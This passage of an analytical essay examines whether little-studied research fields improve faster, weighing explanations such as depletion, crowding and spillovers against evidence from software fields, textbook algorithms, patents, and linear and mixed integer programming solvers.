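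Adding researchers speeds up progress less if that progress comes from spillovers rather than low-hanging fruit. Suppose efficiency in a small field grows by 20% a year, with 4 percentage points from its own research and 16 from methods imported from other fields. With λ at 0.4, doubling the staff multiplies the field's own contribution by 1.32, so total growth rises only to about 21%. If all 20 points came from the field's own research, growth would rise to about 26%.

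The example assumes that the field was already importing everything useful. If it had too few people to do so, new researchers would work through a backlog of existing methods and produce a burst of progress. For a year or two, this could look exactly like a field with many easy discoveries of its own. Telling the two apart requires tracing where each improvement came from. Imported gains should also follow discoveries in the neighbouring field.

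### Crowding

The remaining explanation is that publishing too many papers can slow progress in a large field, as Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. Overloaded readers fall back on well-known work and judge new papers by how they relate to it. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention, and none of them spreads far.

Chu and Evans tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers correlates at about 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74, so the ranking is much more stable. They also counted disruptive papers, which later authors tend to cite without citing the work that came before.

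| Papers published per year | Disruptive papers | Highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The percentages fall steeply as fields grow, but the number of disruptive papers still rises. The last column works out at about 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the smallest field, 360 in the middle one and 600 in the largest, so a field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If highly disruptive papers measured progress and total papers measured effort, λ would be about 0.4, or about 0.7 with the looser definition in the middle column. Either value implies heavy crowding, but a larger field would still make more progress in total.

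Large fields also tend to be old, so depletion could explain some of the apparent effect of size. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans try to separate the two. After adjusting for subject and calendar year, they find that a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so more than half of the raw relationship seems to reflect age or differences between subjects, but an effect of size remains. In electrical engineering, the largest subject, even the same authors cite the most famous papers more often when the field is larger, which is hard to attribute to a new generation of researchers.

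Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. Their measures are also only indirectly related to efficiency. For example, a stable list of famous papers might mean that good ideas go unnoticed, or that the field has found methods that work and is steadily improving them.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* models a field whose speed grows only with the square root of its size, because its members spend so much time catching up. Researchers act at random times, all at the same average rate, and each action is either a step forward or a copy of a colleague who is further ahead. When everyone can see who is in front, only those at the front try to innovate. About 8% of actions are new steps in a community of 100, compared with only 0.8% in one of 10,000.

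The square root is the best case. In a second version, researchers don't know who is ahead, so they divide their time in fixed proportions and copy colleagues at random. By the model's formulas, two researchers who choose the best division of time advance at about 1.06 steps per unit of time, and no community of any size can exceed about 1.44. Beyond a certain point, adding researchers makes almost no difference, which corresponds to a λ near zero. Ideas never get harder to find in this model, and the paper presents the model as a complication for Bloom and colleagues' argument that ideas do get harder to find.

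The third piece of evidence concerns computer science itself. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* covers 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and takes the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract. It uses a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly research attention is spread across these keywords. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Of the 918,862 times a researcher changed subfield, 53.81% were moves into AI, while researchers steadily left systems and theory. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgements also fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

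These figures are consistent with researchers gathering around one approach, but not with the idea that size alone narrows a field. The measure of attention stayed flat from 1990 to 2017, through the rise of the Web and the deep-learning boom that began in 2012, and rose only after the transformer appeared. A successful method may therefore narrow a field more than the number of researchers does. Keywords also show only what people write about, and a field could make rapid gains in efficiency even if everyone works on the same thing.

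Crowding can explain why small fields make more progress per researcher, but it is a weak explanation for why they would grow faster overall. As long as λ is positive, adding people still raises the growth rate, so a large field would be slower in total only if extra researchers did active harm. With constant staffing, crowding alone gives a constant rate of progress, while depletion makes progress slow down. If half the researchers leave, reduced crowding should make each remaining researcher more productive, but it won't bring back the easy improvements already found.

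### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations can apply to the same field at once. The table gives what each would produce if it acted alone.

| Explanation | Across fields | Over time in one field | When new effort arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hanging fruit | More progress for the same effort where past effort is small | Progress slows under constant effort | Large gains in little-studied fields, smaller ones in well-studied fields |
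| Selective reporting | Small fields are both the fastest and the slowest in a complete list | Speed returns to normal after someone picks the field | No special response in little-studied fields |
| Weak baselines | The small field's lead shrinks when someone tunes the old methods | A large first gain, then ordinary progress | Newcomers' gains shrink against a tuned baseline |
| Faster computers | The lead disappears on equal hardware | Gains follow hardware upgrades | Gains only if newcomers bring more computing power |
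| Scale-dependent methods | Usually faster measured progress where computation is plentiful | Gains continue while computation grows, and vary with the reference method | Extra computation matters more than extra people |
| Problem structure | Faster progress where parts can be improved separately, whatever the past effort | Entangled designs slow down sooner, and bottlenecks cause stalls and jumps | Larger gains where the parts are separate |
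| Spillovers | Faster progress in small fields that can borrow from busy ones | Gains follow discoveries made elsewhere | A burst while newcomers import existing methods, then little change |
| Crowding | Less progress per researcher in larger fields, even with equal depletion | Steady progress under constant staffing | Output per researcher falls at once, and recovers if people leave |

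## Testing the claim by comparing fields

The most direct test of the low-hanging-fruit argument is to measure progress in many fields and see whether those with less past effort improve faster for the same current effort. The closest existing data cover four software fields, 113 kinds of textbook algorithm and 30 patented technologies, but all fall well short of this ideal comparison.

### An ideal comparison

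A researcher would start with a list of fields that somebody drew up before knowing how fast each would improve. The list might include every problem with its own chapter in the algorithm textbooks of 1990. The researcher would then follow each problem for ten years, including any that people abandoned.

Every field would need the same measure of progress, such as the amount of computation its best available method needs to reach a fixed standard. Tuning the methods from the start and end of the decade with equal care, then running them on the same machine, would remove the effects of weak baselines and better hardware.

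The researcher would also need to know how many researcher-years had gone into each field before the decade began and, separately, how many researchers worked in it per year during the decade. A single figure for a field's size would combine past and present effort. Because these have opposite effects, they could cancel out and make it look as if neither mattered.

Computing power affects a comparison between fields even when old and new methods run on the same machine, because researchers with faster computers can try more ideas. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of which are hard to explore on the computers of the day. As a test, the post predicts that parallel algorithms should keep improving at their old pace, because progress in parallel hardware has not slowed,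 while hardware that works through one step at a time has recently improved more slowly. If the idea is right, a comparison between fields has to account for the computers that researchers use for experiments.

### The regression

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one factor when the others stay fixed. Here it could take this form:

ln g = a + b ln P + c ln I + d H + e T + error

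The outcome g is the growth rate of efficiency over the decade. P is past effort, I is present effort, H is the growth rate of researchers' computing power, and T is the field's age. The regression estimates the coefficients a to e. If b is −1, for example, doubling past effort halves the growth rate.

The form comes from the Jones law. For a field that started from almost nothing, the law predicts that b = −1 and c = λ, as long as P is adjusted for crowding in past years. A field that started with a good borrowed method has a head start that P doesn't include, which would pull b towards zero.

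The table gives the signs to expect if one explanation alone accounted for the differences between fields.

| Explanation | Past effort (b) | Present effort (c) | What else should predict growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hanging fruit | Negative | Positive | Nothing else needed |
| Crowding | Zero | Between 0 and 1 | Nothing else needed |
| Discoveries that create new ideas | Positive | Positive | Nothing else needed |
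| Faster computers | Zero | Zero | Growth in computing power (positive) |
| Spillovers | Zero | Near zero | Progress in neighbouring fields (positive) |
| Problem structure | Zero | Zero | Number of interacting parts (negative) |
| Weak baselines or selective reporting | Negative at first, then zero after retuning old methods and adding missing fields | Zero | Quality of the original baseline (negative) |

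Age is hard to include because, in a field that has always had the same number of researchers, past effort equals present effort multiplied by age, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. If every field were like this, a regression without age would give b = −1 and c = 1 whatever the true λ. The researcher therefore needs some fields whose staffing has grown quickly, shrunk or stopped.

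Even then, fields with a lot of past effort will often have a lot of present effort too. Suppose the logarithms of the two have a correlation of 0.9. By the rule that Erdil and colleagues apply to the US economy, 100 fields would then separate the effects of past and present effort only as well as 19 fields would if the two were uncorrelated, and four fields would do so less well than one.

Fields that made no progress cause another problem, because their growth rate is zero, which has no logarithm. Leaving them out would bring back selective reporting. Modeling the growth rate itself as a product of the same factors would be better, because it allows rates of zero.

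### Four software fields

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort, r, in four areas of software: computer vision, which covers image recognition; SAT solvers, the logic programs that Grace studied; reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error; and linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. A factory might use linear programming to divide its machine time between products.

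For each field, they took an average doubling time from earlier research and used OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, to count how many people had written relevant papers. They also report the ratio of efficiency growth to author growth, which lets us calculate the growth in authors. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 0.75 years, a continuous growth rate of 0.693 ÷ 0.75, or 92% a year. Dividing that by the reported ratio of 1.45 gives author growth of 64% a year.

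| Field | Period | Doubling time | Efficiency growth per year | Implied author growth per year | Simple ratio | Median r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 92% | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 76% | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 35% | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
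| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 11% | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

These are continuous growth rates, so growth over a full year is higher. A field growing at 64% has 89% more authors a year later.

The four fields rank in the same order by growth in authors and by growth in efficiency. Computer vision grew fastest on both measures, and linear programming grew slowest. In three of the fields, efficiency grew about one and a half times as fast as the number of authors. For SAT solvers, it grew more than four times as fast.

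The four fields can't show whether the growth of effort or the amount of past effort mattered, even though this result seems to point to growth. The two are closely linked in a field whose effort has always grown at a constant rate, because past effort then equals present yearly effort divided by the growth rate. At 64% a year, all past work amounts to about 1.6 years of work at the present level, compared with almost 14 years at 7%. If these fields had always grown at the rates in the table, the fast-growing ones would also have had the least past effort relative to present effort. A young field with flat staffing would help separate the two explanations, as would an old field that had recently expanded.

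The high ratio for SAT solvers may be wrong. Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time from the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law and a statement in another study's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Grace's summary range of 5–15% a year would put the ratio between about 0.6 and 2, although her competition data cover only 2007 to 2011.

The choice of problem also matters in linear programming. The figure in the table comes from a ninefold gain over 20 years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 mixed integer problems, which are closely related but require some quantities to be whole numbers. On this benchmark, commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. If the number of authors in that field also grew by 7% a year, the simple ratio would be almost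 nine instead of 1.5. The benchmark's designer was chief executive of a company selling one of the programs, so he had a reason to show rapid progress.

### Why one observation per field proves little

Erdil and colleagues had only one observation of progress for each field, an average rate over the whole period. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as evidence comes in. Their starting range for r was deliberately wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed this range considerably for each field, but an r of 1.5 or 2 falls inside all four resulting intervals, so the data don't establish that returns differ between the fields.

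The separate estimates of depletion and crowding are even weaker. For computer vision, the 90% interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05. If effort is constant, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 14% at the low end of that interval and 94% at the high end. The median λ is above 1 in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate, the opposite of crowding. Erdil and colleagues found a λ of about 0.4 using much richer data on the chess program Stockfish. The intervals for λ include 0.4 in all four fields, though only just for SAT solvers.

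Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that a single observation can't show whether the Jones law fits a field. It also points out that the efficiency measures differ. The figures for computer vision measure the computation needed for training, while those for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a program needs. A program could learn from half as many attempts and still use more computation. Ranking the four fields by speed of progress therefore compares different quantities.

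### Textbook algorithms

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) has a much larger sample. It draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem. Choosing families that appear in textbooks avoids selecting them for how fast they improved, although textbook authors may still prefer problems that have seen clear progress.

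Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it slowed the growth in the number of steps as the problem gets larger. For example, the maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In 1977, the first method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982, people had reduced this to n² steps, then n log n, and finally n. For a list of 1,000 numbers, that is a millionfold gain in five years, or about 16-fold a year. No further improvement is possible, because any method has to read the whole list. Averaged over the 40 years from 1977 to 2017, the gain is 41% a year.

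Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In most of the fastest-improving families, an early method took exponential time, meaning each additional item multiplied the work, and a later method removed this exponential growth.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
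|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Small efforts could produce very large gains. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a way to build optimal binary search trees, which are used to look up stored items, in about n³ steps instead of exponential time. That same year, Hu and Tucker reduced this to about n log n, which remains the best exact result in Sherry and Thompson's data. Three people achieved the whole improvement in one year. But this one case doesn't show how well three people would usually do, or how many others had already tried.

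Sherry and Thompson did not measure how much attention each algorithm family received. They suggest that some families without progress may have had little attention. This seems to count against the low-hanging-fruit argument, but those families may be like crossword-setting, where only two people were looking for improvements. Without a count of researchers, we can't tell whether a stalled family still had easy improvements.

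The number of algorithms in each family is a rough substitute for a direct measure of research effort. The average is eight, and the family of sorting methods that compare items has 18. A regression could use the number published before a certain date to represent past effort. This measure would be imperfect, because problems where researchers have had success attract more papers and failed attempts often go unpublished. The textbook sample also leaves out the most neglected problems, since a problem had to interest both a textbook author and at least one researcher to be included.

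Some families stopped improving because they had reached a mathematical limit. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues in which around half of the problems already had exact algorithms whose number of steps could not be made to grow more slowly with input size. In a regression, such problems could make depletion look gradual when progress had stopped at a fixed limit. The researcher should record how far each field is from any known limit and separately analyse those that have reached one.

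Li and colleagues also studied algorithms that give approximate answers. Beginning in the 1960s, these opened new possibilities for old problems, so they might have revealed many easy improvements. Of the 118 problems studied, about 40% have approximate algorithms and about 20% have gained significantly from them. For a given problem size and error tolerance, around 85–90% of problems saw no noticeable speed-up over the best exact method. But several improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because an approximate method avoided exponential time.

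These results suggest that a new approach brings enormous gains on a few problems and little on the rest. They show that a new approach won't always have the easy improvements that the first premise of the low-hanging-fruit argument requires. They don't test the argument itself, because the study doesn't count how many people looked for approximations to each problem.

### Heavily funded AI tasks

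Hernandez and Brown's data seem to contradict the claim, because some of the best-funded tasks in AI improved extremely fast. The training computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For machine translation, the computation needed to match an early neural-network system fell 61-fold in three years, a doubling every six months. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think rising investment probably helped sustain the pace.

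Some of their other figures cover very short periods. For the video game Dota 2, efficiency rose fivefold in two months, a doubling time of 25 days. At that rate, the gain over a year would have been about 25,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown warn that the figures for Dota 2 and Go mostly reflect the work of one research group, so they are not comparable with those for image recognition and translation.

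Hernandez and Brown also looked only at tasks that had received large investments and on which people agreed there had been great progress, so the study has no poorly funded tasks for comparison. They acknowledge that heavily funded problems may tend to be ones where progress was already happening. Their data show that well-funded fields can improve quickly, which is consistent with the low-hanging-fruit argument.

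These tasks were also young if the field is defined narrowly. The baseline for translation was a neural network from 2014, and the improved system dated from 2017. Under that definition, the field had little past effort and a large increase in present effort, which are the conditions under which the Jones law predicts the fastest gains.

Measurements like these may miss the most productive period. They start when a system first reaches a certain level of performance, but getting there may already have required large gains in efficiency. Hernandez and Brown suggest that to match AlphaGo by simply enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing program, might have taken at least 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. Leaving out such gains would understate early progress and make a new field look more like an old one.

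Language models now attract far more money than the tasks in Hernandez and Brown's study, but estimates of their progress differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability at 3-fold to 60-fold. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later models match an existing level of capability with less training. In February 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave a best guess of 10-fold, including gains from better training data, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

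Estimates for running models are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about 3-fold a year to algorithms, after limiting the analysis to open models to reduce the effects of competition and removing the effect of falling hardware prices. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools a similar estimate with three based on training and gets 2.5-fold a year.

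Tadepalli also estimates that research staff at leading AI laboratories have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 86%. The last column below shows each efficiency growth rate divided by this 86% rate.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Doubling time | Efficiency growth ÷ staff growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.1 |
| *The Price of Progress*, running models | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.3 |
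| Epoch AI, training | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.7 |
| MIRI, training to match an existing level | 60-fold | 2 months | 4.8 |

By Tadepalli's figures, language models improved at the same pace as computer vision, even though effort on language models grew faster. Language models gained less per unit of effort growth than any of the four software fields by those figures, but more than any of them by MIRI's figure. The ratio also depends on who counts as a researcher, since people outside the leading laboratories contribute ideas and data. Larger training runs may account for some of the apparent productivity of researchers, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains depend on scale.

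The disagreement also matters for forecasts. Tadepalli simulates whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more computers or human researchers. They do in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of it happening. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

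### Effort follows promise

Even with accurate counts and rates, comparing fields may not show which is the cause and which is the effect. People tend to move into fields that already look promising, so fast progress may attract researchers instead of resulting from their work. Economists call this problem endogeneity. Computer vision is a likely case, since Hernandez and Brown credit AlexNet with starting the wave of interest in neural networks. Many of the researchers who joined after 2012 came because of that breakthrough.

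The error can be large. Suppose two fields are identical until a new tool makes research in one of them twice as productive. Researchers notice, and that field's staff quadruples. If λ is 0.4, the extra people raise the growth rate by a factor of 4^0.4, or 1.74, and the tool doubles it. The field now grows about 3.5 times as fast as the other. Someone who didn't know about the tool would attribute the whole difference to the larger staff and estimate λ at 0.9, so crowding would seem almost absent.

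The error can also go the other way. A government might assign more people to an important problem because progress on it has stalled, so heavy effort would accompany slow progress. Erdil and colleagues accept that endogeneity could make research effort look either more or less effective than it is.

Estimates of depletion can also be biased by which fields survive. Researchers tend to leave a field when its ideas run out and stay when they don't. Old fields that are still active may therefore have had unusually many improvements to find, so comparing fields would understate how much past effort reduces later gains. Sherry and Thompson raise a related question about exact algorithms, whose progress slowed after the 1970s. Researchers' move to approximate methods may have caused the slowdown or resulted from it.

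The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort. A lottery among equally good funding applications would be close to ideal. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument in computer chess but could not find a convincing one with enough data. Controlling for past effort, age and computing power in a regression would help with some of these problems, but it would not account for new opportunities that researchers could see but that were missing from the data.

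### Patents across technologies

Patent records cover far more fields than any survey of algorithms. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) divides 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast each one improves. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages client-server networks. The fastest-improving technologies were mostly software, and the number of patents in a technology did not strongly predict its rate of improvement.

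This weak link with size is compatible with the low-hanging-fruit argument. Under the Jones law with constant staffing and a given β, a field's growth rate depends on its age, not its size, so the total number of patents should be a weak predictor of speed and their age a better one. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that technologies with more recent patents improved faster.

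Both results have other possible explanations. Software patents tend to be recent, but software may improve quickly for reasons unrelated to its youth. Singh and colleagues also predicted most of their improvement rates from how central each technology's patents are in the citation network, using a relationship found in 30 technologies with measured performance. Because these predictions already rely on patent data, they are weak evidence about how progress depends on patents.

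The measured technologies also provide evidence against depletion. Singh and colleagues review studies in which performance grew at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades, apart from random variation. In one of these studies, Magee and colleagues (2016) found this steady percentage growth even where the number of patents per year was not growing exponentially. If patents are a fair measure of effort, the Jones law with a positive β predicts that progress would have slowed. Progress in other fields could have made up the difference, since Singh and colleagues regard the steady trend as including spillovers and advances in science. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with strong depletion.

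Differences in design may explain some of the variation in how fast technologies improve. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* uses the frequency of six words in patents as a rough measure of how much the parts of a technology interact. Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster, though with considerable scatter. This fits the model by McNerney and colleagues, in which connections between parts slow progress. The measure also offers a way to include problem structure in a regression.

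Some of the data for a better test are already public. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides performance records and lists of patents. A researcher could count patents before a chosen year as past effort, count those in the following decade as present effort, and compare both with the improvement during that decade. But few of the 30 technologies are likely to resemble algorithm research. Also, if the two counts had a correlation of 0.9, the sample would separate their effects only about as well as six technologies with uncorrelated counts, so it could detect only a very strong effect of past effort.

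## Testing the claim by following one field over time

Following one field over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different fields, because the task and the measure of efficiency stay roughly the same. If easy discoveries explain a field's early speed, its progress per unit of effort should fall as it ages. Existing records allow at least a partial check of this in four cases: linear and mixed integer programming solvers, SAT solvers, the chess program Stockfish, and the nanoGPT speedrun.

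### What a slowdown has to show

A fall in the rate of progress doesn't by itself show that a field is being depleted, because effort may have fallen too. Suppose efficiency in a field grows by 20% a year until half the researchers leave, and then by 10% a year. If λ is 1, meaning that the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, the field is as fertile as before. Steady progress can also hide depletion, as it did for computer chips, where the pace held only because the number of researchers kept rising.

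Progress per researcher can mislead as well, because crowding lowers it too. Under the Jones law, the quantity to follow is:

growth rate ÷ I^λ

This equals θA^(−β), so it falls as efficiency rises if β is positive and stays constant if β is zero. Calculating it requires records of both effort and efficiency, and a rough estimate of λ.

### Thirty years of theory in one release

The most detailed early record covers CPLEX, a commercial solver that the mathematician Robert Bixby originally developed. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes his late 2007 test of twelve versions, from the first that could handle mixed integer problems (1991) to CPLEX 11. He ran each version on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He then compared each version with the one before it on the problems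 that at least one of the two could solve.

| Step | Speed-up | Bixby's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 2.1 | about 3.1-fold | none given |
| CPLEX 2.1 to 3.0 | nearly 5.5-fold | The dual simplex method, a way of solving linear programs, matured |
| CPLEX 6.0 to 6.5 (1998) | over 10-fold | Developers added decades of published theory |
| The other eight steps | about 1.9-fold each on average | various |
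| All eleven steps multiplied | over 29,000-fold | |

The average for the other eight steps is calculated from the total, and the individual steps varied. Bixby concedes that version 6.0 was arguably no better than the version before it.

The largest gain came when the field was already old. Commercial programs had been solving mixed integer problems since the 1960s, and their basic methods had hardly changed since the 1970s. Meanwhile, mathematicians kept publishing better ideas, such as cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. In the 1980s, two groups modified commercial programs to show that such ideas worked on real problems, but the versions on sale stayed the same. According to Gurobi, a rival solver company that Bixby later co-founded, Ed Rothberg and Zonghao Gu went through these published ideas for version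 6.5 and added many of their own.

This is awkward for a simple version of the low-hanging-fruit argument, in which a field's age indicates how much is left to find. Researchers had worked on the theory for decades but had put very little effort into building it into commercial programs. If we define the field as "mixed integer programming", its easiest gains came thirty years late. If we define it as "putting integer programming theory into commercial software", it was little studied, and the gain came almost as soon as somebody tried. The second definition fits the argument better, but it is easier to choose after seeing the result.

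### Has progress on mixed integer problems slowed?

Several studies cover later periods. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, review the earlier studies and add their own test. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020 on the same modern computer. The yearly rates below are averages over each period.

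| Period | Comparison | Speed-up | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 and 11, multiplying the steps | 29,000-fold | 90% |
| 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 and 11, compared directly | 68-fold | 30% |
| 1997–2002 | CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 12-fold | 64% |
| 2002–2012 | CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 4.7-fold | 17% |
| 2001–2020 | Best solvers of each date | 50-fold | 22% |

The first two rows describe the same versions of the same program but differ by a factor of more than 400. Multiplying the steps gives a high figure because the set of problems changes along the way. As solvers improve, harder problems enter the comparison, and new releases usually help most with problems at the edge of what solvers can do. The direct comparison gives a low figure because CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, and each unsolved problem counted as taking 30,000 seconds, a little over eight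 hours, even if it would have taken a year.

The choice of measure therefore affects whether progress appears to slow. According to Koch and colleagues, when an unsolvable mixed integer problem becomes solvable, the reason is almost always a better algorithm. Solving times then typically fall steadily until the problem is easy, after which any further gains come mostly from hardware. Progress on a fixed set of old problems will therefore appear to slow as more of them become easy, but it may not if harder problems keep being added. Hernandez and Brown likewise attribute part of the smooth trend in their 21-year record to averaging over many problems of different difficulty.

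The two CPLEX studies whose periods meet in 2002 still suggest a real slowdown, and they allow a rough estimate of β. Efficiency rose 12-fold in the first five years and 4.7-fold in the next ten. With constant effort, A^β rises by the same amount every year, so it should have risen twice as much in the second period as in the first, which requires a β of about 0.6. If effort grew by 7% a year and there was no crowding, β would have to be about 0.9. But the studies used different problems and time limits, and the first period includes version 6.5, so the estimate may reflect the end of one large backlog more than a gradual decline in the supply of ideas.

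Multiplying the steps gives a milder slowdown. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on these solvers, cites an estimated 780,000-fold improvement from 1991 to 2015. If that figure extends Bixby's, the solvers improved by about 51% a year from 2007 to 2015, compared with 90% a year before 2007.

Yearly gains show no clear further decline since about 2000. The 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found for 2001 to 2020 is slightly higher than the CPLEX figure for 2002 to 2012. It covers only the 105 problems, out of 339, that both old and new solvers finished within a day, so it leaves out what they consider the main achievement, which is solving problems that the old solvers could not. The newest benchmark set has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104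 seconds on those 149. Putting a single number on that gain is risky, because the same solvers and benchmark gave speed-ups from 37-fold to 8,125-fold, depending on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems.

### The latest releases

Gurobi publishes figures for each major release, measured on its own collection of problems. The notices for the last three versions in the table are *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements*, *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* and *What's New*.

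| Version | Gain on mixed integer problems | Gain on problems taking over 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 10.0 | 13% | 24% |
| Gurobi 11.0 | 8.6% | 12.4% |
| Gurobi 12.0 | 13.1% | 18.9% |
| Gurobi 13.0 | 8.2% | 15.9% |
| Gurobi 14.0 | 26% | not given |

Versions 10.0 to 13.0 gained an average of 11% each, about half the yearly rate for 2001 to 2020. Version 14.0, which Gurobi (2026) released in November, gained 26%. The company doesn't say which problems that figure covers. If it covers only hard problems, the jump is much smaller than it looks, because version 10.0 gained 24% on hard problems.

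Gurobi's gains seem to have come early. Bixby reports a 16.2-fold speed-up between version 1.0 in 2009 and version 5.0 in 2012. Around the time of version 13.0, Gurobi put the total speed-up since version 1.1 at 92-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the improvement came in the first three years. The 92-fold figure covers only hard problems and counts each unsolved one as taking ten times the time limit. Both choices tend to raise the figure, so progress probably slowed more sharply than these totals imply. But a new program may improve quickly while its developers fill in missing features, even if the field as a whole does not.

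One company's releases also can't show how fast the best available solver is improving. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several new competitors from China, including COPT in 2019, MindOpt in 2020 and OptVerse in 2021. It cites benchmark results in which Chinese solvers held the top three places for mixed integer problems. So the number of people writing solvers has probably grown since 2019, although nobody seems to have published a count.

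If effort grew while gains stayed flat or fell, progress per developer fell. Koch and colleagues say that each new algorithmic idea helps with a smaller share of problems than the last, which is a more direct sign of depletion. They describe this as the general experience of people in the field, without giving measurements, and add that every release still brings significant improvements.

### Linear programming's late burst

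Linear programming shows the clearest slowdown, but the slowdown came after a burst of progress that began when the field was about forty years old. George Dantzig introduced the simplex method in 1947. By the mid-1980s, after decades of refinement, many people thought the method had little room left to improve. Bixby calls this "totally wrong". From 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made at least one solver about 3,300 times faster, an average of 66% a year.

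The burst began after Narendra Karmarkar published a method in 1984 that moves through the interior of the set of possible solutions, while the simplex method moves along the edges. Karmarkar's work led to practical interior-point methods and revived interest in the simplex method, which improved a great deal in the same period.

Progress then slowed. In 2012, Bixby wrote that the standard algorithms had seen "essentially no improvements" since 2004. Koch and colleagues found a ninefold gain from 2001 to 2020, or about 12% a year. They note that individual algorithms often did not get faster; the gain came because the fastest choice in 2020 beat the fastest choice in 2001. Theory advanced little in those years, which were well before OpenAI's linear programming result of November 2026.

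The number of authors writing about linear programming, a rough measure of research effort, grew by about 7% a year from 1998 to 2018, according to the figures behind the four-field comparison. Continuously compounded efficiency growth fell from 51% a year in Bixby's period to 11% in Koch's. If the number of authors grew at 7% throughout, there were almost three times as many by the middle of the later period, and efficiency growth per author had fallen about 13-fold. Crowding could account for some of this, but with λ at 0.4, the additional authors would have raised efficiency growth by half if nothing else had changed. Most people who write papers don't write solvers, so the author count may be a poor measure of the effort that went into improving them.

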